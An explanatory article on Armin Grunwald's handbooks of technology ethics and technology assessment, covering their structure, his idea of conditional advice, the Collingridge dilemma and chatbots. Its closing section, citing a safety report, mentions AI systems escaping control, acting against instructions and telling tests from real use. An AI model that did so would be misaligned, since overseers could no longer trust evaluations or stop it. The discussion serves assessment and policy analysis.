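# Armin Grunwald's handbooks on the ethics of technology and technology assessment

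## The editor, the field and the organization of the volumes

Armin Grunwald is a German philosopher of technology who has spent most of his career in technology assessment (TA), which studies the possible consequences of technologies to inform public debate and decisions. He edited *Handbuch Technikethik* (2013), a German reference work on the ethics of technology, and prepared its second edition (2021) with Rafaela Hillerbrand, a professor of the ethics of technology and philosophy of science in Karlsruhe. In 2024 he published the *Handbook of Technology Assessment* in English.

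Other people wrote most of the chapters in these books. Of the 80 chapters in the 2013 book, Grunwald wrote only the introduction and an entry on the concept of technology. In the 2024 book, he wrote three of the 43 chapters alone and another three with co-authors. Claims in the other chapters are their authors' own and can't be attributed to Grunwald just because he edited the books.

### From physics to parliamentary advice

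Grunwald described his career to a Karlsruhe colleague, the ethicist Giovanni Frigo, in an interview published as Grunwald and Frigo's *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology* (2026). He trained as a physicist and wrote a doctoral thesis in theoretical solid-state physics, avoiding even experiments. Then he needed an income and joined a software company, where his tasks included a luggage-handling program for a new airport, a change he describes as a shock. He began to study philosophy as a counterweight, and *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno's critique of the idea that reason and technical mastery bring freedom, became his new frame of reference.

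In 1990 the German parliament, the Bundestag, set up an Office of Technology Assessment, known by its German initials, TAB. Grunwald, then 30, learned from his local newspaper's coverage that technology assessment existed as a field. He thought his background in science, software and philosophy might be useful there, and he found a first post at the German Aerospace Center.

In the late 1990s Grunwald was deputy to the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann at a technology assessment (TA) institute in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler. The institute developed an approach called "rational TA", based on the views that empirical knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for good advice on technology, and that people can settle whether a technology is acceptable through reasoned argument, not only through bargaining between interests. Grunwald still holds both views but gave up the label more than ten years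 ago, partly because it seemed to imply that everyone else's approach was irrational.

Since October 1999 he has led the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, the largest institute of its kind in Germany. He has also headed TAB since 2002, so he had been answering parliament's questions about technology for about a decade when he edited the first handbook. Since 2007 he has held a chair in the philosophy and ethics of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which ITAS is part of. He is due to retire in 2027.

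### Technology assessment and the ethics of technology

Technology assessment began as a service to politicians, and its first institution was the Office of Technology Assessment in the US Congress. Grunwald and Frigo trace the field to the practical needs of that legislature rather than to scientific theory. Congress closed the office in 1995, but by then European parliaments had taken up the idea and formed their own network. Grunwald (2024), in *Introduction to the Handbook of Technology Assessment*, defines the field as lying between science and technology on one side and people and society on the other, and as aiming to provide knowledge and orientation for better-informed decisions about shaping technology and dealing responsibly with the results.

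Grunwald divides TA practice into three branches: advice to policymakers, public dialogue, and work alongside engineers. A study for a parliament might compare options for safety standards or research funding. In an engineering project, the assessors might calculate a product's environmental burden from raw material to disposal. Participatory TA, which brings citizens and affected groups into the process, started in the 1980s and is now used in all three branches. Because clients set the questions, some people suspect that TA is a kind of consultancy. TAB responds to this concern by dividing the work by contract, so that the Bundestag chooses the topics and the researchers carry out the studies with scientific independence.

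The ethics of technology (in German, *Technikethik*) is a branch of philosophical ethics that examines the aims, means and consequences of developing and using technology. In the 2013 introduction, Grunwald calls the name a slightly misleading abbreviation, because the field's real object is normative uncertainty rather than technology as such. Normative uncertainty arises when accepted rules do not settle what should be done, or when people disagree about the rules. Ethical reflection is not needed as long as laws, professional codes and habits lead to decisions without conflict.

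He sees moral questions arising from a technology's aims, its means, and its consequences beyond those aims, including unintended side effects. Hardly anyone objects to the aim of curing Alzheimer's disease, while a crewed station on Mars is much more contentious. The means can raise problems, for example, when researchers experiment on animals or when a government wants to store waste on land sacred to an indigenous people.

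Philosophers came to the subject late. Into the 1990s, many people held that technology was neutral and that only its use could raise moral problems. Accounts of the field's origin usually start with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the debate about scientists' responsibility that followed. Grunwald credits Hans Jonas's book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), on responsibility in a technological civilization, with the breakthrough in philosophy.

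Ethics of technology and technology assessment both deal with the consequences of technology, and in Germany in the 1990s their practitioners disagreed about how to do so. In *Technology Assessment or Ethics of Technology*, Grunwald (1999) described each side's criticism of the other. Technology assessors said that ethics had an "operational deficit" because ethicists knew too little about technologies, how they develop and how policy is made to give concrete advice. Ethicists replied that technology assessment had a normative deficit. They said it relied mainly on sociology and economics and could describe technology in detail, but had no justified standards for judging one outcome better than another.

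Grunwald thought both complaints partly right. On the normative side, his example was TAB, whose statutes require it to set out alternative options and avoid recommendations and evaluations. He argued that nobody can strictly separate description from evaluation in practice, because the choice of terms already carries value judgements. Calling a genetic intervention "therapy" or "enhancement", for example, already partly judges it. On the operational side, he wanted ethical reflection to have a fixed place within the practices through which a society develops technology. He concluded that the approaches complement each other and that their relative weight depends on the case. Advice has to be both normative and practical where moral conflict exists, but otherwise ethics is dispensable and an assessment may confine itself to something like a comparison of costs and benefits.

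That last exemption is open to doubt, since someone has to judge whether a moral conflict exists. Grunwald wrote in 2013 that an early task of ethics is to uncover the morally relevant aspects of matters that appear purely technical. On that view, ethicists would need to examine a case before anyone could decide that they weren't needed.

The 1999 article draws mainly on the German debate, where philosophers and social scientists had disagreed about value-free research since Max Weber. By 2026 Grunwald regarded the quarrel as largely over. In the interview he describes a wide consensus that technology assessment has to handle normative questions openly, with ethicists, social scientists and citizens each contributing. Grunwald himself argued for that outcome, but the contents of the handbooks give his account some support. The 2013 book on ethics has a chapter on technology assessment, by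 Marc Dusseldorp, and the 2024 book on assessment has one on ethics, by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The 2024 book also has a chapter on nuclear power that focuses on how the two fields interact.

### The German handbook and its second edition

The publisher, Metzler, came up with the idea for the first book, which was the first handbook on the subject in German.

| | First German edition | Second German edition | English handbook |
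|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2013 | 2021 | 2024 |
| Subject | Ethics of technology | Ethics of technology | Technology assessment |
| Editor | Grunwald | Grunwald and Hillerbrand | Grunwald |
| Publisher | J.B. Metzler | J.B. Metzler | Edward Elgar |
| Pages | 435 | 499 | 494 |
| Chapters | 80 | 92 | 43 |

Chapters in the German editions are about five pages long, the length of a long encyclopedia entry. Those in the English book are about twice as long.

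The 2013 edition opens with Grunwald's introduction, and 79 further chapters follow in five parts:

- six basic concepts, namely technology, risk, safety, progress, the consequences of technology, and responsibility;
- seven chapters of history, among them the atomic bomb, asbestos and the founding of the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection associations;
- 32 chapters on foundations, of which 11 cover the philosophy of technology from antiquity onwards, ten cover ethical approaches such as utilitarianism and human rights, and 11 cover topics that cut across technologies, such as work, waste and democracy;
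- 25 fields of technology in alphabetical order, from agriculture to ubiquitous computing;
- nine chapters on practice, including law, the precautionary principle, citizen participation and ethics committees.

More than half of the book deals with concepts, history and foundations. A reader interested in nuclear waste can go straight to the five or six pages on it, but the reasons for judging one solution better than another are mostly elsewhere in the book, linked by cross-references. The part on fields covers both what Grunwald calls the classics, such as nuclear power and genetic engineering, and subjects that ethicists of technology seldom discuss, such as food processing and spaceflight.

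Grunwald's entry on technology shows how the conceptual chapters work. He argues that a thing counts as technology when someone considers it as a means to an end. The same thing can count as something else in another context, so nobody can sort objects into technical and non-technical ones. For example, a bronze sculpture is art, but it counts as technology when a householder uses it to knock down a burglar, and a washing machine could be part of an art installation in a gallery. He adds that neither philosophy nor the sciences have a generally accepted concept of technology, and that ethicists usually follow existing usage.

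He took the same approach as an editor. Grunwald explains in the introduction that strict uniformity in words like "risk" or "responsibility" was neither possible nor desirable, because it would have narrowed the book's range of perspectives. The authors brought their own concepts and diagnoses, and he added notes on differing usage where he thought them necessary. He did set a loose common framework, which distinguishes morality (the convictions and rules that people actually hold) from ethics (systematic reflection on them) and assumes that judgements about technology are open to argument. Two authors can still reach different verdicts on a risk because they disagree about the facts or the values at stake, or only because they mean different things by "risk". It therefore helps to name the chapter's author when quoting a definition from the book.

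The Grunwald and Hillerbrand edition keeps the main parts in the same order. Metzler describes it as thoroughly updated, with 19 new chapters, and names four of them: automated driving, big data, 3D printing, and value sensitive design, a method for building chosen values into a technology during its design. *Künstliche Intelligenz/Maschinelles Lernen* (Heil 2021) covers artificial intelligence and machine learning, which had no chapter of their own in 2013. Most of the additions that can be identified are fields of technology, and most of those are digital.

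Of the book's 92 chapters, 19 are new. The other 73 come from the earlier 80, so about seven of the old chapters must have been dropped or merged with others. Other parts of the book show continuity. For example, the philosopher who wrote the 2013 chapter on feminist philosophy of technology also wrote the new version, *Feministische Technikphilosophie* (Ernst, 2021).

In the same year Grunwald also edited *Technikfolgenabschätzung. Handbuch für Wissenschaft und Praxis* (Nomos) with Stefan Böschen, Bettina-Johanna Krings and Christine Rösch. ITAS's *New handbook on technology assessment* (2021) shows that this German handbook on technology assessment has its own plan and is not an edition of any of the three volumes described here.

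### The English handbook and its readers

After Grunwald's introduction, the *Handbook of Technology Assessment* has four chapters on context, covering technology policy, the changing relations between science and society, innovation, and the demand for assessment. The second part, on practice, is by far the largest, with 18 chapters. Its first three chapters follow Grunwald's division of the field: science advice, public participation, and work within science and engineering. Seven case studies of technologies follow: nuclear power, autonomous vehicles, chatbots, genome editing, health and care, climate engineering, and industrial production.

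Eight chapters then cover five countries (the United States, China, India, Japan and Russia) and three regions (Latin America, Africa, and Central and Eastern Europe). Their titles suggest that the field has spread unevenly. The one for Japan includes "TA-like activities", the Russian one is about the education of engineers, and the African one is about the capacity that institutions still need. None of the eight chapters is about western Europe, where Grunwald's two institutions operate.

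The third part covers theory in eight chapters. Three are on knowledge, ethics and democracy, and the other five present particular approaches, such as hermeneutic TA, which interprets the meanings and visions attached to a new technology before anyone can know its consequences. The next eight chapters cover methods, and three more cover neighbouring fields such as responsible research and innovation, a policy approach that tries to bring social and ethical concerns into the innovation process. Grunwald's epilogue is about technology assessment for a "good" Anthropocene, the proposed name for an age in which human activity shapes the planet.

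The parts are in the reverse order of the German book, where foundations come before the fields of technology. Grunwald puts practice first because, as he says in the interview, a theory of technology assessment would have no object without an existing practice, and theorizing is worthwhile only if it eventually improves that practice. In his view, ethics of technology also takes its problems from outside, but as a part of philosophy it starts with concepts and theories that are older than any of the technologies in question.

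The intended readers differ as well. For Grunwald's 2013 edition, Metzler listed teachers and students of philosophy, the social sciences and technical subjects, along with politicians, ethics committees and policy advisers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Chapters on the TÜV and on the assessment guideline of the Association of German Engineers suit these readers. A reader in Nairobi, unlike one in Vienna or Berlin, would need a good deal of explanation before using them.

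ITAS's *New TA handbook out now* (2024) justifies the English book by the worldwide growth of technology assessment and recommends it to the field's scholars, practitioners and students, and to students of neighbouring subjects such as risk assessment. This list is partly advertising, but the change of language, the move to a British publisher and the regional chapters also suggest a more international and specialist readership than that of the German editions, which introduce a branch of philosophy to educated German-speaking readers, many of whom will never work in it. The English book covers much more of the world and lets people who already practise or study technology assessment compare their methods and institutions with those of colleagues abroad.

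## What the handbooks say ethics and assessment can contribute

### Conditional advice

In the 2013 handbook, Grunwald gives ethicists of technology an advisory role and leaves the decisions to others. He starts from normative uncertainty, which he regards as a normal by-product of technical success. When people gain control over something they used to accept as nature or fate, they have to make choices, often without established criteria or procedures. Ethicists can also work on uncertainties that might arise later, so that some guidance exists before anybody has to decide.

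Ethicists work out which moral assumptions lie behind competing judgements about a technology's aims, means and consequences. Their results must stand up in discussion to be more than one person's opinion, and that discussion can only start if the participants already share some central concepts and rules of argument. Grunwald calls this basis a "pre-deliberative agreement" and says that more concrete questions require a larger one. For example, two people need little common ground to discuss whether risk matters morally, but to agree on a limit for a food additive they also need similar views about evidence and acceptable danger.

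A conclusion reached in this way holds only for people who accept the agreement behind it. Ethicists can therefore give only conditional advice, of the form "if you accept these premises, this follows". A society's democratic institutions decide whether to accept the premises.

Conditional advice is a middle position between subjectivism and letting experts settle moral questions for everyone else. People can argue about such advice, because anyone can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whereas subjectivists hold that moral views are mere preferences that people can only bargain over. It also leaves the moral questions themselves open, since no electorate has given ethicists a mandate to settle them.

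### Nanoparticles in food

Grunwald illustrates this with the question of whether it is responsible to use nanoparticles in food. In the interview by Grunwald and Frigo he adds the purpose, which is to make food keep longer. He does not spell out any premises, but an argument of the kind he has in mind could look like this:

| Step | Content | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Factual premise | Existing tests cannot rule out that these particles harm people who eat them regularly. | Toxicologists, on the evidence |
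| Factual premise | Other methods keep the food fresh for just as long. | Food technologists, on the evidence |
| Normative premise | An additive that might harm health should stay off the market if other methods do the same job. | Parliament, or a regulator acting under its laws |
| Conclusion | These particles should stay off the market for now. | It follows for anyone who accepts all three premises, and the regulator puts it into effect |

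Ethicists check whether the conclusion follows from the premises and identify unstated premises. Suppose parliament prefers a different rule, under which adults may take small or unknown risks if a label informs them. On the same facts, the advice would then be to require a label instead of a ban. An ethicist can set out both arguments and their assumptions, but can't make either rule binding.

Grunwald leaves it to democratic institutions to decide which premises to accept, whatever their kind. This suits the rule about health risks better than the two factual premises, because a parliament can decide how much evidence it wants before it allows a product, but its vote can't change whether the particles are harmful. Grunwald partly addresses this in the interview, where he says that researchers must be able to criticize an assessment and that any contradiction with established scientific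 knowledge would be a serious problem.

For the same reason, Grunwald denies that ethics can act as a licensing authority and issue certificates of ethical harmlessness. A licence is unconditional, so to grant one, ethicists would have to lay down the premises themselves, on behalf of people who may reject them. He applies this even to nuclear power, saying that ethics cannot determine whether its use is responsible. In the 2024 handbook's chapter *Nuclear power*, Taebi, Lagendijk and colleagues (2024) see a similar role for ethics in spelling out the normative dimensions of complex decisions about nuclear energy and waste.

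Grunwald and Frigo contrast TA with environmental impact assessments, which authorities use to approve industrial plants, bridges and dams. An impact assessment has to be standardized and rest on sound data because opponents may challenge it in court. TA is more exploratory and often starts before such data exist.

Conditional advice can still influence a decision. In the interview, Grunwald says that assessors have an effect by choosing a topic or by adding an option when others claim there is no alternative. TAB, the German parliament's assessment office, studied a prolonged power blackout, and the study had an impact before TAB published any results. Grunwald accepts this influence as part of being an "honest broker", someone who widens the range of options instead of recommending one. He admits that his view assumes arguments count in politics alongside power and lobbying, and that some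 people will find this too idealistic.

The second edition of Grunwald and Hillerbrand's handbook (2021) came out between these two statements of Grunwald's position. In 2026 he still described ethics as conditional, spoke of "if/then-chains" and used the nanoparticle example, so there is no sign that he changed his mind around then.

### Objections and replies

The sociologist Ulrich Beck compared ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft, because innovation moves too fast for ethicists to do more than follow it. Grunwald reports this objection and two related ones, that technology evolves by its own laws and that globalization prevents ethics from influencing it. He replies that these objections are hardly specific to ethics, since they cast doubt on whether anyone can steer technology at all.

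That is correct, but it doesn't refute them, because if nobody can steer technology, ethicists can't either. His examples elsewhere in the introduction are more helpful. He says public debate played a major part in Germany's exit from nuclear power and influenced the European Union's rules on genetically modified organisms. Political argument can evidently change the course of a technology. But the German dispute over nuclear power lasted for decades, so that example is a poor answer to a complaint about speed.

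Three other objections are aimed at ethics more directly. Some critics fear that ethicists will exaggerate tiny risks or invent moral concerns, and so hold up progress. Others fear that ethicists will argue real concerns away and declare a technology acceptable. The 2013 introduction has no specific reply to any of these. Conditional advice helps a little, because it states its premises and readers can see which are exaggerated, but it helps less against a biased choice of questions. Hansson (2024), in *Ethics and technology assessment*, names the choice of topics, conflicts of interest and scientific integrity as prominent ethical problems in carrying out assessments.

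The interview describes some safeguards. The parties on the responsible Bundestag committee must reach consensus on TAB's topics and on approving its reports. Grunwald's institute in Karlsruhe, ITAS, has considerable basic funding from a research association and avoids becoming dependent on private companies. Grunwald concedes that assessors who work close to political institutions may still censor themselves, for instance by not questioning economic growth. The consensus rule, which keeps one party from slanting a report, can't correct an assumption that all the parties share.

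The objection about responsibility also comes partly from Beck, who wrote of "organized irresponsibility". So many people contribute to a modern technology that hardly anyone can be held responsible for the outcome. On this view, an ethics of responsibility has nobody to address and only reassures the public. Grunwald says ethicists must take the objection seriously, but he does not answer it in the introduction.

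Grunwald answers the objection that ethicists who look ahead are only speculating, because nobody can predict the consequences of technology. Uncertainty is a widely recognized problem, and *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (Brey, 2017) calls it the main one for the field. Grunwald replies that ethicists who waited for certain knowledge would always arrive after the damage. They would be left with "repair ethics" and could not provide the guidance people expect from them.

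### The Collingridge dilemma

This reply leads to a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to shape before its effects are known but hard to change afterwards. Smolka and Fisher, in *Technology assessment in science and engineering*, a chapter of the 2024 handbook, divide this into an information problem and a power problem. Early on, advisers don't know enough about the effects. By the time the effects are visible, companies and governments have spent so much money and effort that changing course may no longer be feasible.

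Grunwald considers the dilemma exaggerated. He argues in Grunwald and Frigo that the strict choice between "too early" and "too late" is artificial, since most assessment takes place somewhere in between. The kind of reflection should change with the stage of development:

- At an early stage, assessors clarify concepts and ask what is new and what is at stake. He places the first debates about synthetic biology and human enhancement here.
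- In the middle, when possible products come into view, assessors can develop scenarios and compare policies.
- Later, when engineers discuss specific designs, assessors can work with them on particular effects and values. Nanoparticles in food are also a concrete matter by now, involving regulation, labelling and consumer protection.

Nanotechnology has moved through these stages. Some 20 to 25 years ago, members of parliament in Britain and Germany wanted advice on it, but almost nothing was known about its effects, and there was too little data for an environmental impact assessment. Such assessments of nanoproducts are now feasible.

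The answer does explain what assessors can do at each stage, but it gives up part of what people hoped to get from early advice. Grunwald and Frigo acknowledge that one side of the dilemma "fully applies" at the start, and that speculative reflection gives little direction for political action. Grunwald also argues that the dilemma would make assessment impossible, whereas assessment works. But the existence of assessments shows only that people can produce them. Whether an assessment changes a technology depends on whether there is a time when assessors know enough and the technology is still open to change, which is not guaranteed in every case.

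His 2026 comments on acceleration make this doubt more serious. Digitalization and global competition are shortening innovation cycles, while careful analysis, public deliberation and the weighing of alternatives take time. If the cycles keep shrinking, he says, assessment could "always" come too late to influence innovation, though he adds that this is not a prediction. He still concedes much of Beck's point about the bicycle brake, because matching the method to the stage only helps if each stage lasts long enough for assessors to do the work.

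### Interpreting visions of the future

For the earliest stage, the 2024 volume offers hermeneutic TA, the interpretation of the visions attached to a new technology. *Hermeneutic technology assessment* (Mehnert and Grunwald, 2024) presents it as a correction and extension of the classical approach, in which assessors study consequences. People cannot observe the future directly, so they imagine it using their current knowledge, values, fears and expectations. Hermeneutic assessors study these "present futures" rather than the "future present", the future that will actually arrive.

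Suppose a company announces that synthetic biology will soon let engineers build organisms to order. A classical assessor would estimate the effects, while a hermeneutic assessor would ask who is making the promise and to whom, what idea of life it assumes, and why people believe it. These questions can be answered now, even if the organisms never appear. They also matter in practice because, as Mehnert (2024) points out in *The Futures Circle*, speculative statements about new technologies affect both the public discussion and how the technologies develop.

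In the Grunwald and Frigo interview, Grunwald dates his work on visions from about 2005 and his hermeneutic approach from about ten years later. The nanotechnology debate was one of two experiences that led him to the hermeneutic approach, because the established study of consequences "simply did not work" there. He now thinks that the "rational TA" he helped to develop in the 1990s underestimated how far people mix knowledge, values, and hopes or fears about the future in their judgements. Janich (2024), in *Hermeneutical understanding*, suggests that linguists could help to separate them, since ideas and evaluations of the future consist of language.

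Hermeneutic TA avoids the objection about prediction without refuting it. A minister deciding on a research programme learns what people hope and fear from it, but not what it will do. Sand (2023), in *The Questions of Hermeneutic TA*, asks whether hermeneutic TA fits some of the most fundamental commitments of technology assessment. It may be in tension with the commitment to practical advice, because the interpretation of a vision may not favour any of the available options.

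Hansson also warns ethicists that focusing on unrealistic scenarios with little practical relevance has often impeded the ethical analysis of emerging technologies. He writes that they should learn from the attention assessors pay to reasonably plausible developments. Hermeneutic assessors can accept this as long as they treat an extravagant vision as evidence about the people who promote it. His criticism would apply to them if they began to debate the vision as if it were about to come true.

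Hansson's own proposals are more practical. He recommends that assessors use ethical checklists, ethical matrices and ethical risk analysis. An ethical matrix is a table with the affected groups on one side and moral principles on the other, which makes it harder to overlook a group. It is most useful once assessors know roughly which groups will be affected.

### Social researchers in the laboratory

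Smolka and Fisher focus on the "midstream", the period between the setting of a research agenda and the regulation of a product. Their method, socio-technical integration research (STIR), places a social scientist or humanities scholar in a laboratory, usually for 12 weeks. The visitor observes the work and regularly discusses routine decisions with the researchers. For each decision they fill in a grid with four fields: the opportunity for a choice, the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the outcomes.

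In the pilot study, a nanotechnology researcher learned through these conversations that an experimental catalyst raised concerns about contamination and disposal, and replaced it with a less harmful one. In another study, biotechnology researchers in industry at first thought social considerations were outside their professional responsibility, but came to see them as "part of the job". Researchers have used the classic version of the method in more than 80 studies.

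These cases partly answer the objection that responsibility is too widely divided to assign, because a particular person chose the catalyst and could choose another. But Smolka and Fisher note that many social and ethical effects appear only after a technology has left the laboratory, and no individual researcher controls those effects.

The method also raises a question for Grunwald's division of labour, in which democratic institutions decide whether to accept the premises, because no parliament voted on the catalyst. In the classic version, the visitor promotes no values of their own and works with concerns that the researchers raise, which resembles conditional advice. In a newer, little-used version, the visitor may introduce values, and someone then has to explain who chose them.

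Smolka and Fisher also report doubts about whether such integration is possible. The sociologist Sabine Maasen has asked whether it may be an "impossible project", and others point to different quality standards and unequal power between social researchers and engineers. A team in Mexico found that funding, bureaucracy and changes in government policy made it harder for researchers to reflect in this way.

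Another approach is to build moral values into the product itself. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes this approach, which began outside technology assessment and may now count as part of it. Grunwald and Frigo express a reservation about such methods. Grunwald agrees that engineers should design with well-considered values, but he sees a remnant of technological determinism in the hope that good design will largely prevent unwanted effects. People use products in ways their designers did not expect. He therefore wants assessors to accompany research and development, then monitor products and their consequences once in use.

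## AI, robotics and digitalization in the volumes

### The German editions

The 2013 handbook has no chapter on artificial intelligence (AI). It covers digitalization, the spread of digital data, networks and software through work, services and private life, mostly in six short chapters in the part on fields of technology. Their subjects are information (Jessica Heesen), the internet (Karsten Weber), military technology (Jürgen Altmann), robotics (Michael Decker), security and surveillance technology (Sandro Gaycken) and ubiquitous computing (Klaus Wiegerling), the building of computers into everyday objects and surroundings. Together they fill about 30 of the book's 435 pages.

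In the 2013 introduction, Grunwald mentions data protection on the internet as one of the problems that technical progress has brought. He also places the internet and ubiquitous computing among the "big debates", which go beyond advice on a particular product. The debate here is whether individuality will end as electronic media connect people more closely. A change in regulation cannot settle that, and Grunwald thinks such questions belong more to philosophical anthropology, the study of what human beings are, than to applied ethics.

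The second edition has a new chapter on big data by Gernot Rieder, besides Heil's chapter on AI and the one on automated driving. *Big Data* (Rieder, 2021) describes big data as the automated collection and analysis of large amounts of data. In the abstract, Rieder mentions credit scoring, predictive policing, precision medicine, personalized advertising and smart cities, and notes that hardly any area of life is unaffected.

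Rieder's chapter overlaps with the ethics of AI. He cites Jenna Burrell's article on why people often can't see how a machine-learning system reached its result, and a journalistic investigation of bias in the software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He also cites the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. Surveillance and data protection were the obvious digital topics in 2013, but by 2021 people also worried that software might judge them by methods nobody could explain to them.

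### Chatbots as social robots

None of the chapter titles in the 2024 *Handbook of Technology Assessment* mentions AI. The chapter closest to the subject is *Assessing chatbots from a sociotechnical perspective* (van Est, Kool and Royakkers, 2024). It classifies chatbots as social robots, meaning machines that interact with people socially, and calls them the most commonly used type. Although chatbots have no body, this label connects them to an older discussion about robots. In the early 2000s, ethicists were arguing about robot pets for lonely people, and many of their questions apply equally to software.

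According to the abstract, the chapter first examines what kind of machine a chatbot is and which technical characteristics influence how it intervenes in social practices. It then discusses the social, ethical and anthropological issues. This order makes sense because small technical differences can change a chatbot's social role. For example, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can become a confidant, while one without memory is more like a reference book. A human-sounding voice, constant availability and a tendency to agree with the user could have similar effects.

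The authors concentrate on four issues that they group together as dehumanization. The abstract names the issues without defining them, so the meanings below are the usual ones and the examples, from a care home, are only illustrations:

| Issue | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objectification | Treating a person as a thing to be managed | The home leaves conversation with residents to a chatbot to save staff time. |
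| Paternalism | Overriding people's wishes for their own good | The chatbot keeps urging a resident to exercise after she has refused. |
| Deception | Leading people to believe something false | A resident believes that the chatbot misses her when she is away. |
| Social de-skilling | Losing social abilities through lack of practice | A resident gets used to a chatbot that never disagrees, and finds her neighbours harder to deal with. |

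Deception is the hardest of these to address with a simple rule. Monti and colleagues (2026), writing about companion chatbots such as Replika, draw on robot research that describes a kind of deception in which people come to believe that the machine can return their feelings and deserves them. A notice that the user is talking to software corrects only the belief that the chatbot is a person, since someone can know that Replika is a program and still feel that it cares. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, treat anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to other things, as key to understanding social robots.

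Measures against one of the four issues can also make another worse. For example, banning affectionate chatbots to prevent deception would be paternalistic towards adults who understand what they are using and enjoy it. Less human contact is not always a loss to patients either, since a patient who is too ashamed to describe a symptom to a nurse might tell a chatbot.

Social de-skilling is mainly an empirical claim, and the effect could go either way. In the Rathenau Instituut's Dutch study *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel* ("How many pixels is a hug", 2026), participants were open to practising social skills with a machine in a safe virtual setting. But they asked whether people wouldn't learn such skills better from another person, and they wanted clear conditions for the use of chatbots as therapists. Participatory TA can add such views on specific uses to a list of issues drawn up by experts,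 and they are more useful to a health ministry than a general verdict on chatbots.

### Vehicles, care, work and digital methods

Fleischer and Schippl (2024), in *Autonomous vehicles and autonomous mobility*, also warn against general verdicts, pointing out that "autonomous vehicle" is an umbrella term for several technical variants. A slow shuttle on a fixed route might replace a bus driver, a robotaxi might draw passengers away from trains, and a private car that drives itself only on motorways still needs someone who can take over. These variants raise different questions, so a city council can't do much with a single assessment of all three.

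Schippl (2024) asks in the title of his article, *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles*, whether the problem is a Collingridge dilemma or a lack of normative orientation. The question is whether authorities mainly need more knowledge of how the technology will develop, as people often assume, or clearer goals for it. A council that has already decided it wants fewer cars in the centre can set conditions for robotaxis before it knows how many there will be. It would still need evidence on whether robotaxis increase traffic, so a clear goal reduces the problem of early ignorance without removing it.

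Grunwald wrote the 2024 chapter on health and care himself. In the Grunwald and Frigo interview, he recalls a study of care robots for the Bundestag that raised the question of what society understands by good care, which goes well beyond the efficiency of the care system. In his 2013 entry on technology, he had already used medicine to illustrate a common contrast between "cold" technology and human warmth, with critics of high-tech medicine complaining of too many machines and too little empathy. A robot that lifts patients might give nurses more time to talk to them or give the hospital a reason to employ fewer nurses, and the robot's design doesn't determine which happens.

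In the chapter on industry, *Assessing technologies in industrial production*, Krings and Moniz (2024) focus on work. They start from the hypothesis that the growth in such assessments over the past three decades reflects concern about social problems, including effects on employment and the qualifications jobs require. Krings also wrote the 2013 handbook's chapter on work and technology. In the interview, Grunwald discusses the idea, from the debate about automated factories, that robots and workers are supposed to cooperate "on equal footing". He asks whether this means equal rights or a share in decisions. Workers might also want to know who sets the pace of work and who is liable if a robot injures someone.

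Large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, also appear in the 2024 book as a possible tool for assessors. In the abstract of *Digital Methods for Technology Assessment*, Riousset and colleagues (2024) argue that digital methods can help assessors detect weak signals (early, still rare signs of a new development), explore opportunities and risks, and learn what the public prefers. Such methods can also let people deliberate together across distances and languages. They add that assessors need suitable infrastructure and a deep understanding of the methods' limits, and they name large language models as a particular area for future research and use.

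### Loss of control and human survival

The 2013 introduction contains one sentence on human survival. After listing problems such as nuclear accidents, climate change and genetically modified food, Grunwald adds that people have even worried, and still worry, about whether humanity will continue to exist. He cites only Jonas's 1979 book. The sentence shows that Grunwald counted such fears among the reasons an ethics of technology arose. It is not a warning about AI, since Jonas was concerned with the power of technological civilization in general.

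Grunwald's entry on technology in the same book touches on loss of control. He reports the views of the philosopher Günther Anders (1956), that modern people run helplessly behind their own technical creations, and of Herbert Marcuse, that economic and technical systems subjugate people. Grunwald objects that such interpretations depend on strong assumptions and do little to clarify what technology is. His objection leaves open whether people could lose control of a particular technology.

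No chapter title in the 2024 volume refers to loss of control or human survival. The abstracts on chatbots, vehicles and industry deal with harm to individuals and relationships, changes in transport, and jobs. One would expect these subjects from a field whose clients are mostly parliaments and ministries responsible for particular sectors.

### Judging AI by its uses or by its capabilities

This choice of subjects also follows a principle. Grunwald wrote in 2013 that moral problems are seldom, and perhaps never, about technology as such, but always about technology in a concrete context. For AI, this means assessing a chatbot as a therapist or tutor instead of the model that runs it.

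This approach has clear advantages, because the same model can be harmless when it drafts a letter and dangerous when it advises a suicidal teenager. Once assessors know the setting, they can identify and consult the people affected, and they know which laws apply and who can change the arrangement. The four dehumanization issues all depend on such details. For example, nobody could decide whether a language model is paternalistic without knowing who is using it and what that person wants.

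One argument for assessing general capabilities is that the most powerful AI systems can be used in many settings. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026), an assessment by a large group of experts from many countries, covers "general-purpose AI", meaning models that can do many different kinds of tasks. It describes what these models can do before turning to their risks, which it divides into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. A model that can find security holes in software can help either a bank's defenders or a thief. People may also find new uses while assessors are still working through the likely ones.

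Grunwald's account of technology supports this point. In the 2013 entry he writes that people invent new purposes for existing technology, and that its development and use often go beyond the original aims and bring surprises. Such surprises are limited with a washing machine, but a general-purpose model can acquire a new use whenever somebody types a new request, so an assessment that covers only the intended uses will soon be incomplete.

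Assessing AI by its uses works least well for loss of control. The safety report describes this as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Nobody chooses loss of control as a use, and studying how hospitals or schools use AI would not be the right way to look for it. Assessors instead have to ask what a system can do without supervision, whether it tends to act against its instructions, and whether its developers can stop it.

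Capability tests have weaknesses too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that pre-release results do not reliably predict how models behave in real use, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Test results also cannot show whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on the benefits, who bears the risk and whether those people had a say.

The two approaches therefore suit different decisions. A government deciding whether a company may release a model, and with what safeguards, needs evidence about the model's capabilities, while a hospital considering the same model for its patients needs an assessment of that use. The chapters on chatbots, vehicles and work are much closer to the hospital's problem. They are less useful to the government, because it has to make decisions about some dangers before there are any uses to study.

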